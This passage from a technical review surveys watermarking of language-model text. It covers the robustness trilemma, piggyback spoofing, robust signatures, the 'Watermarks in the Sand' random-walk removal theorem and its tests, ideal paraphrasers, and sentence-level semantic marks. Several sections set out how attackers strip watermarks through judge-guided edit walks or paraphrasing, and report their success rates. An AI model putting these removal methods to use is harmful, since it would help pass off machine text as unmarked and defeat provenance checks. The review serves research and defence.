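*Catch-22* concludes that no watermark can be robust, stealthy and reliably verifiable at once. These goals do conflict for watermarks that change the model's probabilities. If 30 per cent of the tokens were replaced, the operator of the 60 per cent green-list mark would have to raise the green share to about 64 per cent to detect it in the same amount of text. This roughly doubles the divergence from unmarked text. If the green list is fixed, an observer who has worked it out can detect the stronger mark in about half as much text. Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay prove that every watermark that changes the model's probabilities leaves a statistical trace that grows with the length of the text.

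In this framework, watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities leave no such trace. Editing still weakens Aaronson's mark, and the operator can't strengthen it by increasing a bias because his scheme has none. But the trace is absent only if the keyed numbers are not reused, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* argues that observers without the key can even imitate marks such as Aaronson's.

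The trilemma has an exception in the edit-robust scheme of Christ, Golowich and colleagues, which uses pseudorandom codes. The scheme combines all three properties against efficient observers if the text has enough entropy and the permuted codes conjecture holds. An observer with unlimited computing power could still find the mark, but this is true of any scheme with a short key, robust or not.

These codes withstand more editing but are less efficient. Mazor and colleagues' hashing method needs about 103,000 tokens for the two-word source when the text is unedited. If an editor replaces 30 per cent of the tokens without regard to the codeword, it needs 1/0.7⁶ times as many, or about 875,000. Christ, Golowich and colleagues' scheme tolerates edits that are harder to withstand, but its detector slows down sharply on predictable text. The exponent in their bound on its running time grows as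 the inverse fourth power of the entropy, so halving the entropy makes the exponent 16 times as large.

The trilemma therefore usefully describes many practical schemes at ordinary text lengths, but it is not a law for all watermarks. Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay propose choosing a type of watermark according to how much editing the operator expects. They score each type by adding its AUROC after editing to a term that shrinks as its z-score rises. Their selection rule had the highest score among eight families of watermarks on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. However, an operator has to choose before knowing what users will do with the text.

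### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Robustness also creates a risk of forgery. Suppose someone edits the sentence "The committee approved the budget" in a marked 200-token report, changing "approved" to "rejected". Responses of that length in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test had an average z-score of about 8.4. If the report started with that score and the window is one token, the change affects the scores of two tokens and lowers z to 8.1 at worst, far above the threshold of 4. The detector would still attribute the report to the model, although its main claim is now false.

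Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this piggyback spoofing in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*. They counter it by putting two signals into every token, using separate keys. The robust signal depends on a window of one token, so it survives most small edits. The fragile signal depends on all the preceding text, so any change disrupts it from that point on. Both use tournaments like SynthID-Text's, which preserve each token's average probability.

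The detector has three possible verdicts. If both scores are high, the text is intact. If only the robust score is high, someone has tampered with it. If the robust score is low, the detector finds no watermark. The software standardises spaces, invisible characters and look-alike letters before hashing, so changes that a reader can't see don't count as tampering.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B, with 500 texts for each combination of model and dataset. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, its detection rate for tampering was over 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single-signal watermark. But a late edit leaves most of the fragile signal in place. For example, changing a figure in the last ten tokens of a 300-token text would leave at least 290 fragile scores unchanged. The result also doesn't show whether an edit corrected a spelling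 mistake or reversed a conclusion.

### Signatures that tolerate changes

A digital signature offers much stronger protection against forgery. The operator signs a text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the operator signed exactly that text. Changing even one bit of the text invalidates the signature. Christ and Gunn, among others, hid such signatures in generated text, but they gave up robustness to gain this protection.

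If every altered text counts as a forgery, a watermark can't be both robust and unforgeable. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, avoid this contradiction by defining which texts count as close. A text close to one of the model's responses should pass the test, but no efficient attacker should be able to produce a passing text that is far from every response the attacker has seen. The usual limit on false positives is a weaker guarantee because it covers only text written independently of the key, and a forger can study marked responses.

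Their construction uses a property-preserving hash. An ordinary hash can show only whether two texts are identical, but this one produces short digests that also reveal whether the texts are close. The watermarking software works in blocks:

1. It generates a block of text and computes the block's digest.
2. It signs the digest with an ordinary digital signature.
3. It hides the digest and the signature in the next block, using a robust code, and repeats the process.

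To check a text, the detector extracts the digest and signature from one block, verifies the signature, and compares the digest with the block before it. A forger would have to break either the signature scheme, by producing a valid signature on a new digest, or the hash, by finding a text that falsely appears close to one the operator had signed.

A pseudorandom code alone does not give this protection. If every bit has odds of 70 to 30, even an unedited response differs from its codeword in about 20 per cent of its bits. Another string could differ from the codeword in a different 20 per cent. The detector would rate that string as equally well marked, even though it differs from the response in about 40 per cent of its bits.

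The changed report about the committee would still pass Lin and colleagues' test because only one word differs. They address this by recovering the original text. For substitutions, the detector can also use the hash to identify which bits changed, so it can display "approved" next to "rejected". A person can then decide whether the operator should be responsible for the edited version. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single definition of closeness could settle all such cases.

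The guarantee against forgery does not cover the last block, which carries the previous block's signature but has no signature of its own. The digest takes up a fixed share of a block's length, so the next block needs enough entropy to hold it. The scheme tolerates a constant share of substitutions if the operator keeps the detection key secret, but the version that anyone can check tolerates only a share that shrinks as the security level rises.

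Fairoze and colleagues (2025) found it impractical to combine robustness, unforgeability and public detection for images in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. Their approach needed compact descriptions that are similar only when the images look alike, but they could easily find different-looking images with similar descriptions. Lin and colleagues' hash rules out the equivalent attack on text, but only because it measures closeness by counting changed bits. They acknowledge that this measure misses many ways of removing a watermark. It doesn't yet cover insertions and deletions, though they expect similar signatures for those edits to be achievable.

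## The argument that rewriting can remove any mark

The robustness guarantees in the previous section apply only when an editor changes a limited number of symbols. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) drop that limit and require only that the edited text be as good as the original. They prove that an attacker who meets two conditions can remove any watermark, visible or invisible, without knowing the key or which scheme the operator uses.

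### Strong and weak watermarks

In their terms, a weak watermark resists only a stated class of changes, such as replacing up to a tenth of the tokens. At a minimum, its detector recognises unchanged text. A strong watermark resists every attacker with limited computing power, unless the attacker makes the text significantly worse. The edit-robust codes of Christ, Golowich and colleagues are weak because their guarantee holds only up to a fixed rate of edits.

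Anthropic expects some of the watermark in Claude's text to survive light editing, but says that replacing every word will remove it. It adds that a text rewritten this thoroughly may no longer count as AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person did the rewriting, but the attacker in the theorem can use another program to rewrite the text, which would then still be machine-written.

Weak watermarks can keep machine text out of training data and make cheating on an essay less convenient. The Kempner Institute's *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post about the theorem, argues that most situations with a real adversary call for strong watermarks. Delbianco and colleagues read the theorem as ruling out a universal guarantee, which does not make deployed marks useless. The European code of practice similarly asks signatories to test their marks against particular changes, including word substitution,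 paraphrase, translation into another language and back, and deliberate attacks.

To define a strong watermark, Zhang and colleagues need a measure of quality. They use a function Q(x, y), which grades response y to prompt x on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker receives a marked response y and produces a new text y′. The attack succeeds if the detector rejects y′ and

Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

The new text can differ in meaning from the old one. A student who asked for an essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade, and it may argue the opposite case. Users who need particular content can specify it in the prompt, and Q will then give a low grade to any text that omits it.

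In other respects, the definition favours the operator. The detector has the secret key and the prompt, and the operator may change the model's inner workings. The attacker can only query the marked model and run weaker programs. An attacker with an equally good unmarked model would not need to remove the mark, since they could use that model to answer the prompt.

### Why a long walk ends at an unmarked text

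Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can judge quality, at least up to the level of the marked model's own answers, and can make small random changes to a text, such as replacing a few words. At least some fixed share of these changes must preserve quality, and a long enough series of them must be able to turn any good answer into any other.

The attacker repeatedly proposes a change, keeping it if the new text is at least as good as the original response and discarding it otherwise. This is a random walk over the good answers. If the changes can lead from any good answer to any other and don't trap the walk in a regular cycle, the current text depends less and less on the original response. The mixing time is the number of steps until that dependence is negligible.

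Suppose a prompt has about a million good answers that differ at 20 places, where either of two words will do. At each step, the attacker picks a place at random and tosses a coin to decide which word goes there. Once the attacker has picked every place at least once, coin tosses have determined all 20 words, so the text no longer depends on the key. This takes 72 steps on average, and after 150 steps the chance that any place has been missed is below 1 per cent. With 200 such places, it takes about 2,000 steps to bring that chance below 1 per cent.

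The rest of the proof uses the false positive rate, α. If α is one in a million, the detector can flag any given text under at most one key in a million, so on average over keys it flags only about one of the million answers. A reliable mark makes the model write that answer almost every time, but a walk whose position no longer depends on its starting point reaches it about once in a million attempts. In general, the detector flags the final text with probability at most α plus whatever dependence on the starting point remains.

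The number of attempts is proportional to the mixing time divided by the share of changes that preserve quality. If half of the changes preserve quality, the walk takes about twice as many attempts as it would if all of them did.

In its simplest form, the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − α)/2, where α is the false positive rate. If α is one in ten, the attack succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The rate is halved because this version assumes that answers are connected only at quality levels from the median of the marked model's responses upwards, and half of the responses may start below that level. If answers are also connected at lower quality levels, the success rate approaches 1 − α.

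The proof makes no assumption about how the operator made the mark or whether anyone can see it. An operator therefore gains no robustness by giving up stealth, unlike in the trilemma in *Catch-22*, where the two trade off. The same walk would remove even a green-list mark strong enough for any reader to notice. Only a higher false positive rate would help, but a detector that flags a large share of all good answers is of little use.

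The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantees for bounded edits or the limit that Francati and colleagues set by counting changed symbols, because the walk can change any number of symbols.

A prompt with only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format, leaves no room for a watermark or for harmless changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a watermark and an attack both need many good answers, so a prompt that allows one will usually allow the other. A prompt could still allow a watermark but not the attack, because the attack's walk also needs small steps that connect the good answers.

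### A condition that leaves only one answer

Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help attackers more than operators, but they do not prove it. They illustrate the idea with a thought experiment inspired by a complexity theory result by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani.

Suppose a prompt has N good answers. A user adds the condition that a hash of the answer, read as a number, must fall in the lowest 1/N of its possible range. Each answer has a 1 in N chance of meeting the condition, so on average one will. If exactly one does, a model that finds it has no other good answer to choose, so the text can't carry a mark. For large N, this happens 37 per cent of the time. No answer meets the condition another 37 per cent of the time, and several do the other 26 per cent. In those cases, the user can try a different hash.

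Zhang and colleagues noted in November 2023 that models could not evaluate even simple hash functions. Models that write and run code can now compute them exactly, but a model also has to find the right answer. If the hash has no structure to exploit, finding it takes about N drafts. A model could feasibly write a thousand drafts, but no model could search through the roughly 2⁴⁸⁰ typical versions of a 200-token text with 2.4 bits of entropy per token.

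A milder condition would remove only part of the room for a mark. If one draft in 1,000 met the condition, the model would lose about 10 of its 480 bits of freedom. The thought experiment is therefore a good argument that a model has less room for a mark when it follows instructions more strictly, but it isn't a practical way to remove a mark from an essay.

### The tests of 2023

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the walk on news articles that Llama-2-7B had completed, typically with 200 tokens. They tested Kirchenbauer's green-list method, a variant called Unigram that uses one fixed green list, and EXP, a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues that preserves the model's probabilities. They then used GPT-4, which was not part of the attack, to compare each edited text with the marked original.

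| Scheme | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer's green list | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The preference score runs from −1, a strong preference for the original, to +1, a strong preference for the edited text. The score of −0.09 means that strong preferences for the original outnumbered those for the edited text by 9 in every 100 comparisons. Slight preferences count as zero, so the score would not reflect a small but consistent loss of quality. It also covers only texts from which the attack had removed the mark.

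Whether a z-score of 1.6 counts as removal depends on the detector's threshold. Zhang and colleagues used 1.645, which allows 5 per cent false positives. If the scores of edited texts vary as much as those of unmarked texts, about half of the edited green-list texts would exceed this threshold, but fewer than 1 in 100 would exceed the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. Stricter thresholds, which protect innocent writers, therefore make removal easier, as the theorem implies.

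Longer texts did not solve the problem, because the z-score of edited text levelled off with length while that of unedited text kept rising. The program that proposed the edits was much weaker than Llama-2-7B. When it wrote 40 articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked version to each of them. The quality checks were therefore essential, and the attack did more than replace a good model's writing with a poor one's.

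One published example shows damage that may not show up in an average. The prompt was for an essay on whether beginners are more likely than experts to make important contributions. The watermarked essay opened by restating that claim. The edited version opened with "In any field of inquiry, the beginner is king" and used "scholarly" three times in its first few sentences. It was still on topic, but a teacher might well have given it a lower grade.

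In a talk called *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Boaz Barak, who co-wrote the paper, described its assumptions as natural but open to debate and the attack used in its tests as imperfect.

### Do the edited texts forget their origin?

In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions with newer models. They used Llama-3.1-70B to write 270 marked texts for prompts in education, journalism and fiction. The marks came from Kirchenbauer's method and two schemes, SIR and Adaptive, which also take the meaning of the preceding text into account.

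The mixing time of a real walk is too hard to calculate. In theory, it is at most proportional to

(1 / (1 − g)) × ln(1 / (π_min ε))

where ε is the dependence on the starting point that one is willing to accept, and π_min is the long-run probability of the least likely text. The number g, the second-largest eigenvalue of the walk, measures how slowly the most persistent trace of the starting point fades. In the example with 20 places, each step leaves a given place alone 95 per cent of the time, and g is 0.95. Now suppose the good answers form two groups of equal size, and only one step in a million crosses from one to the other. Then g is about 0.999998, and the walk takes some 500,000 steps just to reduce the trace of its starting group to 37 per cent of its original strength.

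Since nobody can compute g for a network of all possible essays, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested for mixing indirectly. They took two responses to the same prompt, ran a walk from one, and asked a language model which response the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would have been right only half the time. In 4,555 tests, with budgets of 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the size of each edit, Llama-3.1-70B alone identified the origin 98.8 per cent of the time. Two stronger models resolved the remaining cases, so every edited text still held some trace of its origin.

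This is strong evidence that the walks had not mixed, but a text can lose its mark and still be traceable to its original. Suppose a text has 1,000 places with two equally good words each, and a mark has made 60 per cent of the words green, giving a z-score of 6.3. A walk then redraws 90 per cent of the words by coin toss. The z-score falls to about 0.6, far too low to detect the mark. Yet someone who compared the result word by word with two candidate originals would still pick the right one about 99 per cent of the time.

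Comparing a rewritten text with the complete originals is easier than detecting its watermark, because the detector relies on only a slight excess of green words. A language model can also recognise an essay by its argument or a story by its characters, which may survive when the wording changes. Mixing guarantees that the watermark is removed, but it can also be removed without mixing.

### How often removal preserved quality

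To test the assumption about judging, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons of texts before and after editing, then checked how well automated judges predicted the human verdicts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on some of the comparisons, achieved an F1 score of 77.4 per cent. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. The paper's abstract describes this result as 77 per cent accuracy.

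That judge cost too much to use at every step, so a less reliable one guided the attacks. Human readers found that about a third of the edits it approved had made the text worse.

Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a mark as removed if the text's final score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Ten volunteers then compared the marked originals with edited versions that had lost the mark, using up to 20 of these for each combination of scheme and edit type. The table averages results over seven edit types, and its last column reduces the removal rate by the share of texts the volunteers thought were worse than the originals.

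| Scheme | Mark removed | Mark removed and text judged at least as good |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer's green list | 24% | 10% |
| SIR | 44% | 17% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 4% |
| All three | 26% | 10% |

An attacker who could watch the detector's score and stop at the lowest point would have removed the mark in 36 per cent of cases instead of 26. Delbianco and colleagues note that the European code lets providers restrict access to text detectors whose results may mislead, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can still use them. Such a restriction would also prevent attackers from seeing the score.

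The averages include some almost useless attacks, but a real attacker would choose an effective one. The most successful combination removed the mark from 75 per cent of texts, or 49 per cent after the adjustment for quality. These texts, too, remained traceable to their originals, so a mark can disappear long before the random walk has mixed.

The design probably makes the marks look more durable than they would be in use, because its threshold allows about 2.3 per cent false positives. An operator who tolerated only 1 in 100,000 would miss more of the edited texts.

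The human review may also overstate the loss of quality. The volunteers reviewed 289 texts and judged 117 (40 per cent) at least as good as the originals. They could call two texts equal, but if they seldom did, even edited texts of the same quality as the originals would have lost about half of the comparisons. Part of the fall from 26 to 10 per cent could therefore be noise. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that their group of reviewers was small and may not have been representative.

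The findings are still a reason to interpret the 2023 tests cautiously. A walk guided by an automated judge often failed to remove the mark within the allowed number of edits, and when it succeeded, people often preferred the original text. The findings do not refute the theorem, which does not cover an attacker whose judge is unreliable or whose walk stops too early.

### What stronger models would change

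Zhang and colleagues rely on the common view that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that the reverse may be true for language models. Developers train these models to continue text plausibly, mostly on finished work, so the training data includes few drafts marked with an editor's objections. As a result, a model can rate a text as good because it is fluent.

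This objection concerns the judges available when Harel-Canada and colleagues ran their tests. They expect that reasoning models or better reward functions could reach the accuracy an attack needs. The theorem only requires a judge that can tell good text from bad up to the marked model's own level. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the marked model itself as the judge, so the judge should improve as the model does. Human readers disagree, which limits how well any judge can predict their verdicts, but an attacker only needs a text that the intended reader will accept.

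The assumption that small steps connect all good answers may be harder to restore. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a prompt for a story with two excellent answers, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Turning one into the other through small edits would probably produce muddled mixtures of both along the way. If the attacker rejects every text below a high standard, the good answers may fall into separate groups, with no way for the walk to move between them.

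An attacker whose random edits cannot change a story's plot can still replace its wording, which is where a green-list mark lies. This limit on edits would protect only a mark that used the key to choose the plot. To keep false positives at one in a million through the choice of plot alone, the model would need at least a million plots that the attacker's edits could not turn into one another.

Stronger models can also make larger changes without lowering the quality, such as rewriting a whole scene at once. This should connect more of the islands of high-quality text and shorten the walk. If a single change can replace the text with a completely new answer of equal quality, the walk mixes in one step, but an attacker who can do that doesn't need the marked text. The theorem matters most for attackers who can improve or vary a good answer but could not have written it.

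More capable rewriters remove more of a mark in a single paraphrase. *AliMark* (2026) reports that detection of SynthID-Text marks had an AUROC of 90.5 per cent after rewriting by Pegasus, a small older model, and 62.6 per cent after rewriting by GPT-3.5, where guessing would give 50 per cent. These results are little evidence of whether a long walk mixes, but they suggest that an attacker with a better model will need fewer steps.

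### An ideal paraphraser

Other impossibility theorems assume a more powerful attacker, so their proofs are shorter. In the extreme case, the detector must recognise a marked output after every possible change that preserves quality. Any good output can be treated as a changed version of any other, so this detector would have to flag all good outputs, including unmarked ones. Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena (2024) state a theorem of this kind in *CLUE-MARK* and conclude that a designer must choose between robustness and undetectability. They chose undetectability for their image watermark, which survives compression and slight changes in brightness.

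Some pseudorandom codes make a watermark both undetectable and resistant to a limited number of edits, so designers do not have to choose between undetectability and weaker kinds of robustness. In the extreme case, where a watermark must survive any rewriting that preserves quality, giving up undetectability would not help, because the detector would still have to flag every good output.

In *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks*, Sato, Takezawa and colleagues (2023) prove that a single function can erase, with little loss of quality, every reliable mark that barely changes a text's meaning. The function needs only the text, not the key or the prompt. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the attacker in this theorem has unlimited time and can sample from the original, unmarked model. Their own attacker has neither advantage, which makes their theorem more relevant to practice, although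 they have to assume that the walk mixes.

In *Fragile by Design* (2025), Falahati and Golab treat paraphrasing as a game between the operator and an attacker who wants to remove the mark without changing the text's meaning. They prove that, under idealised conditions, no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible.

A simple case shows how rewriting can remove a watermark. A paraphraser works out exactly what a text means and replaces it with a random draw from everything the original model might have written with that meaning. If the watermark leaves the odds of each meaning unchanged under every key, the new text has the same distribution as unmarked text and does not depend on the key. The detector therefore flags it no more often than the false positive rate allows.

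The conclusion depends on the condition about meanings. If the operator uses the key to choose between plots for a story, a paraphraser that keeps the plot also keeps the mark. Averaged over keys, each plot can still appear with its ordinary probability, so this mark could be distortion-free. Sato and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that their theorem fails for marks that may change the meaning. Designs that tie the mark to meaning try to exploit this exception. The walk of Zhang and colleagues doesn't have to preserve the plot, so it could still remove such a mark if its steps connect one plot to another.

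Real paraphrasers fall short of this ideal. They copy some phrases, keep the order of the points and add stylistic patterns of their own. But only features that still depend on the key help the detector. If the joint distribution of the rewritten text and the key is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of that of unmarked text and an independent key, the detection rate for rewritten texts can exceed the false positive rate by at most 10 percentage points. A paraphraser can therefore have an easily recognisable style and still remove the mark, as long as that style does not depend on the key.

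Falahati and Golab also find that robustness is fragile against imperfect paraphrasers. They propose measuring it with two numbers, ε for robustness and δ for how far the paraphrase distorts the meaning. They thus ask how much meaning an attacker must give up to remove a mark, instead of whether the attacker can remove it. For a mark in the wording alone, the loss of meaning could fall to almost nothing as paraphrasers improve.

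## Marks placed in meaning instead of wording

Since paraphrasing changes wording more than meaning, several schemes use the key to choose between sentences with different meanings, instead of between words.

### Sampling until a sentence fits

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, start with an encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They trained theirs so that a sentence and its paraphrase point in nearly the same direction. Three secret planes, oriented at random, cut the space of vectors into eight regions. The software then writes one sentence at a time:

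1. It finds the region of the previous sentence, which determines a pseudorandom choice of two allowed regions for the next sentence.
2. It draws a complete sentence from the model and computes its region.
3. It keeps the sentence if the region is allowed and the vector isn't too close to any of the planes. Otherwise it draws another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The detector splits the text into sentences and counts those in allowed regions. An unmarked text of 12 sentences has about three in allowed regions by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a text with all 12 in allowed regions has a z-score of 6.

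This method discards most of what the model writes. With two of eight regions allowed, each sentence should take four draws on average. The actual average was 5.3, probably because the regions are not equally likely, and it rose to 13.8 when the software also rejected sentences near a plane. Generation then took about 21 times as long as without a mark, although a server could draw the candidates in parallel.

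Rejecting borderline sentences helps because a paraphrase moves the vector slightly, which can push a borderline sentence into another region. Without this step, 72 per cent of sentences stayed in their region after paraphrasing. A sentence's score also depends on the region of the sentence before it, and both sentences stay in their regions only about 52 per cent of the time. On average, about 7.5 of 12 sentences would still be in allowed regions, including those that land there by chance. A detector needs eight to keep false positives below 1 per cent, so it would miss about half of these texts. *Catch-22* similarly finds that the more often editing moves a sentence's meaning into another region, the more it weakens sentence-level marks.

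Hou and colleagues tested 200-token news texts from OPT-1.3B at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. They detected the watermark in 93.9 per cent of unedited texts, 56.2 per cent after rewriting by Parrot, a small paraphrasing model, and 33.9 per cent after rewriting by GPT-3.5. For Kirchenbauer's green-list method, the rates were 98.4, 31.5 and 17.4 per cent.

A successor, *k-SemStamp* (2024), replaces the planes with clusters of typical sentences from one kind of text. Candidate sentences then tend to lie closer to the centre of a region, so the software rejects fewer of them. But the mark is less robust if the encoder was trained on a different kind of text.

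### Splitting the candidates at the median

SemStamp changes the model's odds. Suppose 80 per cent of the model's next sentences would fall in region A and 20 per cent in region B, and the key allows one of the two at random. A then appears only half the time. Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMark*, prove that a scheme of this kind preserves the odds only if all regions are equally likely. Their own scheme draws a new boundary for every sentence, so that half of the candidates always lie on each side:

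1. The software draws 64 candidate sentences from the model.
2. It measures how closely each candidate's vector aligns with a secret direction and splits the candidates at the median.
3. A key bit decides whether the upper or the lower 32 remain.
4. The software repeats the split with three more directions, each at right angles to the others, which leaves 16, then 8, then 4 candidates. It picks one of the last four at random.

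Averaged over the key bits, each of the 64 candidates is equally likely to be picked, so the result follows the same distribution as an ordinary draw from the model. Each sentence also supplies four pieces of evidence instead of one.

To check a text, the detector has to estimate the medians by drawing new candidates for every sentence, which requires the model and the prompt. An offline version assumes every median is zero, so its detector needs neither the model nor the prompt, but its encoder preserves the odds only approximately.

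Huo and colleagues tested 500 web texts of up to 12 sentences, written by Mistral-7B. The table gives the percentage that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Scheme | Unedited | Pegasus | Parrot | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer's green list | 100.0 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 54.2 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8 | 47.0 | 31.4 | 7.4 |
| SemStamp | 92.5 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 69.2 |
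| k-SemStamp | 100.0 | 49.2 | 54.8 | 43.9 |
| PMark, online | 100.0 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| PMark, offline | 99.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

With 64 candidates per sentence, the software has to generate about 64 tokens for each one it keeps. In a separate comparison at equal detectability, Huo and colleagues report 16 tokens for online PMark and 99 for SemStamp. The PMark figure suggests about 16 candidates per sentence, so it doesn't measure the computation needed for the results in the table.

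The paraphrasers in these tests rewrote one sentence at a time, and the detector had the original sentence boundaries. PMark ties its key bits to sentence positions, so merging two sentences near the start would misalign the rest. In a harder test, GPT-3.5 could merge and reorder sentences, and the software instead derived the key bits from the meaning of the previous three sentences. Online PMark caught between 75 and 97 per cent of these texts, depending on the model and dataset, while k-SemStamp caught less than 10 per cent. The samples may have been small, since two of the reported rates, 88.46 and 96.15 per cent, equal 23 and 25 out of 26.

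*SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) places a continuous signal in the sentence vectors. The detector combines this signal over the whole document in a way that doesn't depend on sentence order. The paper reports better results than 12 recent schemes on three models.

### Giving similar words similar scores

Schäfer and colleagues avoid the cost of drawing whole sentences. Their scheme, DEW, changes the odds of individual tokens, as a green list does, but bases the changes on meaning. An encoder turns the preceding tokens into a vector, and the language model's own table supplies a vector for each candidate token. The key scrambles both vectors in a way that roughly preserves distances. DEW then adds this amount to the candidate's logit:

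λ tanh(γ √n c)

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the scrambled vectors, n is the number of entries in each, λ sets the strength of the boost, and γ controls how soon it levels off. Without a mark, √n c averages about zero with a standard deviation of about one. With λ = 2.5 and γ = 0.5, a token one standard deviation above average gets a boost of 1.16, which multiplies its weight by 3.2. Because "large" and "big" have similar vectors, they get similar boosts, and swapping one for the other preserves much of the signal.

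Schäfer and colleagues tested 200-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B at a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the texts, the detector caught 54 per cent of DEW's marks, 24 per cent of k-SemStamp's and 20 per cent of the green-list marks. After translation into German, it caught 52 per cent of DEW's marks and under 3 per cent of each of the other two types. However, they set the thresholds using unmarked English text, so the real false positive rate for German text could differ. DEW took 27 per cent longer than unmarked generation, and k-SemStamp took 15 times as long as unmarked generation.

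Whether giving similar words similar scores helped depended on the attack. With a weaker mark (λ = 2), removing this feature raised the detection rate after paraphrasing from 35 to 57 per cent but reduced it after German translation from 44 to 4 per cent.

*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) sorts the vocabulary into four clusters of tokens with related meanings. A keyed number steers the choice of cluster while preserving each token's average probability. Ai and He tested the method on Llama-2-13B texts paraphrased by DIPPER, which can also reorder text. With DIPPER at its strongest setting and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, their detector caught 54 per cent of the texts, compared with 31 per cent for the green-list method.

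### How much signal survives a perfect paraphrase

All of these schemes face a limit that follows from a standard inequality. Let K be the key, M the meaning of the marked text and Y the version written by the ideal paraphraser from the previous section. That paraphraser chooses its wording without regard to K, so Y can reveal something about the key only through the meaning. The data-processing inequality states that processing can't add information, so for any given prompt

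I(K;Y) ≤ I(K;M) ≤ H(M)

The meaning M of a text has to include everything the paraphraser keeps, such as the order of the points. A paraphrase then carries no more information about the key than M does, and M can't carry more than its own entropy. A watermark can therefore survive paraphrasing only if there is freedom in what the text says.

The same reasoning limits detection. If the mark leaves the average odds of each meaning unchanged, the detector must miss at least this share of paraphrased texts:

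Σ max(Q(m) − α, 0)

This is the earlier formula for the minimum miss rate, with meanings in place of responses. Q(m) is the total probability of all texts with meaning m, and α is the false positive rate. Ai and He prove that this is the exact minimum when an attacker may replace a text with any other that has the same meaning, and describe an idealised scheme that achieves it.

Suppose each sentence of an essay could make any of four points equally well, whatever the other sentences say, which gives it two bits of freedom in its meaning. A five-sentence essay then has 1,024 possible meanings, so at a false positive rate of one in a million a detector can catch at most 0.1 per cent of the paraphrased essays. With ten sentences there are just over a million possible meanings, and the detection rate could reach 100 per cent.

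A factual question leaves much less room for a watermark. The answer to "In which year did the Berlin Wall fall?" can be phrased in many ways, but only one year is correct. If the model always gives that year, M has zero entropy, and a detector's chance of recognising a paraphrase is no higher than its false positive rate. If a user asks for five facts in any order, the 120 possible orders add 6.9 bits of entropy, but only if the paraphraser keeps the order.

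PMark's strong results are compatible with this limit because its tests used open-ended continuations of web texts and book summaries, where the next sentence could say many different things. Some of the surviving signal may also have been in phrases that the paraphrasers copied. The limit doesn't cover attackers who are free to change the meaning, and they can remove more of the signal.

A text's meaning has far fewer bits of entropy than its wording. Twelve sentences of 20 tokens, at 2.4 bits per token, have 576 bits of entropy, but if each sentence could make one of four equally likely points, only 24 of those bits are in the meaning. PMark's four splits would then require up to four bits per sentence, but the meaning has only two. The rest of the signal would have to be in the wording, which an ideal paraphraser replaces.

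### When the encoder misjudges a paraphrase

A detector relies on an encoder to estimate a sentence's meaning, and the encoder may place the sentence and its paraphrase on opposite sides of a boundary.

Huo and colleagues prove that a paraphrase can flip one of PMark's scores only if that score lies within √(2d) of the median, where d is one minus the cosine similarity of the old and new sentence vectors. At a similarity of 0.95, this distance is 0.32. They also observe that most scores lie within 0.08 of zero, so when the median is near zero, the theorem protects few scores unless the similarity is above about 0.997. Ordinary paraphrases do less damage than this worst case because the paraphraser doesn't know the secret direction. In 768 dimensions, a change of length 0.32 in a random direction typically moves the score by only about 0.01.

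Sentence-level marks can also be sensitive to small edits. In tests with book summaries by Mistral-7B, deleting 15 per cent of the words cut k-SemStamp's detection rate from 99 to 48 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, while the green-list rate stayed above 99 per cent. A few missing words can move a sentence's vector into another region, and when a text has only a dozen scores, relatively few such errors can prevent detection. PMark's extra evidence helped keep its online detection rate at 98 per cent.

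### Letting the key influence content

A mark in the meaning has to affect what readers learn. In an example from Hou and colleagues, the prompt is about Boeing working on a successor to Concorde. The unmarked continuation described a team developing a supersonic jet, while the SemStamp version described a plan for a space elevator. SemStamp works by choosing among continuations that differ in this way, but one pair of texts doesn't establish that the mark caused the change, since two unmarked outputs can also differ.

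The influence is explicit in *SemTrace* (2026), a method for tracing whether a language model has had access to a protected document. Each hidden bit corresponds to a choice between two factual alternatives grounded in the document, and the detector checks which one a later text supports. A reader loses little if both alternatives are true and relevant, but if a question has only one true answer, using the key to choose between alternatives introduces errors.

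PMark's average over keys doesn't remove this influence, because an operator normally uses one key. If four arguments answer a common question equally well, that key could steer most users towards the same argument.

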